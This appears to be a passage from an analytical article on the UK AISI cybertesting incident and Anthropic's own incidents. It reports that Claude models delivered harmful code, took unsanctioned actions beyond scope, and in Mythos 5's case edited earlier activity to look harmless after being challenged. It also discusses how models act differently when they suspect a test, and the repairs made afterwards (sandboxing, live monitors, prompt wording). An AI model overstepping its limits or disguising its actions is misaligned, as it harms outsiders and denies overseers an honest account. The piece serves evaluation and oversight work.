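| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main stated reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
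| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that there was no workable way to attack, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because it correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs.

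Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty, which goes beyond the September diagnosis. Anthropic had found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the company's own four incidents, but in the AISI incident the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

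### Why did newer models behave better?

Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model and its successors much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on the reason. Anthropic had argued in September that better training environments were probably responsible, citing the experiment with added alignment training. AISI replies that it can't confidently credit better alignment, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs.

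A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no harm, which makes it look worse than it would be in real use. Suspecting an alignment test has the opposite effect, since the model may behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, always after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

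Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's experiment supports the training explanation because it compared two continuations of the same model. But it measured them in simulations, and the added training might also have taught the model to recognise a test. AISI's evidence is a correlation, and more capable models might be both better behaved and better at recognising tests. For now, AISI seems right to be cautious about the size of the improvement. It also advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because models sometimes write this in real use. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

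An outside investigation might settle some of this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed by 9 September to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. By 5 December 2026, METR had published no findings on either set of incidents, and its related publications have other subjects. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concerns OpenAI's agents, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own report. Almost everything known about why the Claude models acted as they did therefore comes from Anthropic, which developed them, and AISI, whose test went wrong.

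### The repairs and what they assume

Anthropic and AISI didn't wait for an agreed cause. They changed several layers of defence at once, and each change assumes a different explanation.

| Change | Cause it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic asks its testing partners to block internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation; AISI is building finer network controls | The environment let the models reach outsiders |
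| Prompts say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", and list what is in scope | The prompt was false or left out the limits |
| Testers check that each task can be solved as intended | Impossible tasks push models towards forbidden routes |
| Monitors watch runs as they happen and can stop them | Nobody noticed in time |
| Anthropic's pre-release tests include impossible tasks with mixed signs of simulation and reality | Earlier tests missed the disposition |
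| Anthropic repairs or removes training tasks that reward cheating | Training rewarded finishing by any means |
| Anthropic adds training in which stopping is the right answer | Training had a gap |

The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. The first is close to certain for Anthropic's incidents. The second has good support from Opus 4.7, which stopped completely after an operator's note, but less from Mythos 5, where a scope reminder had lost much of its effect after three turns. AISI's runs only partly support the third. Some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution, but in other runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed.

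Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that UK AISI had run such agents without a network sandbox. AISI now accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). AISI can meet that requirement without deciding whether biased reasoning, recklessness or a misleading prompt caused the attacks, but doing so protects outsiders only from models inside a test.
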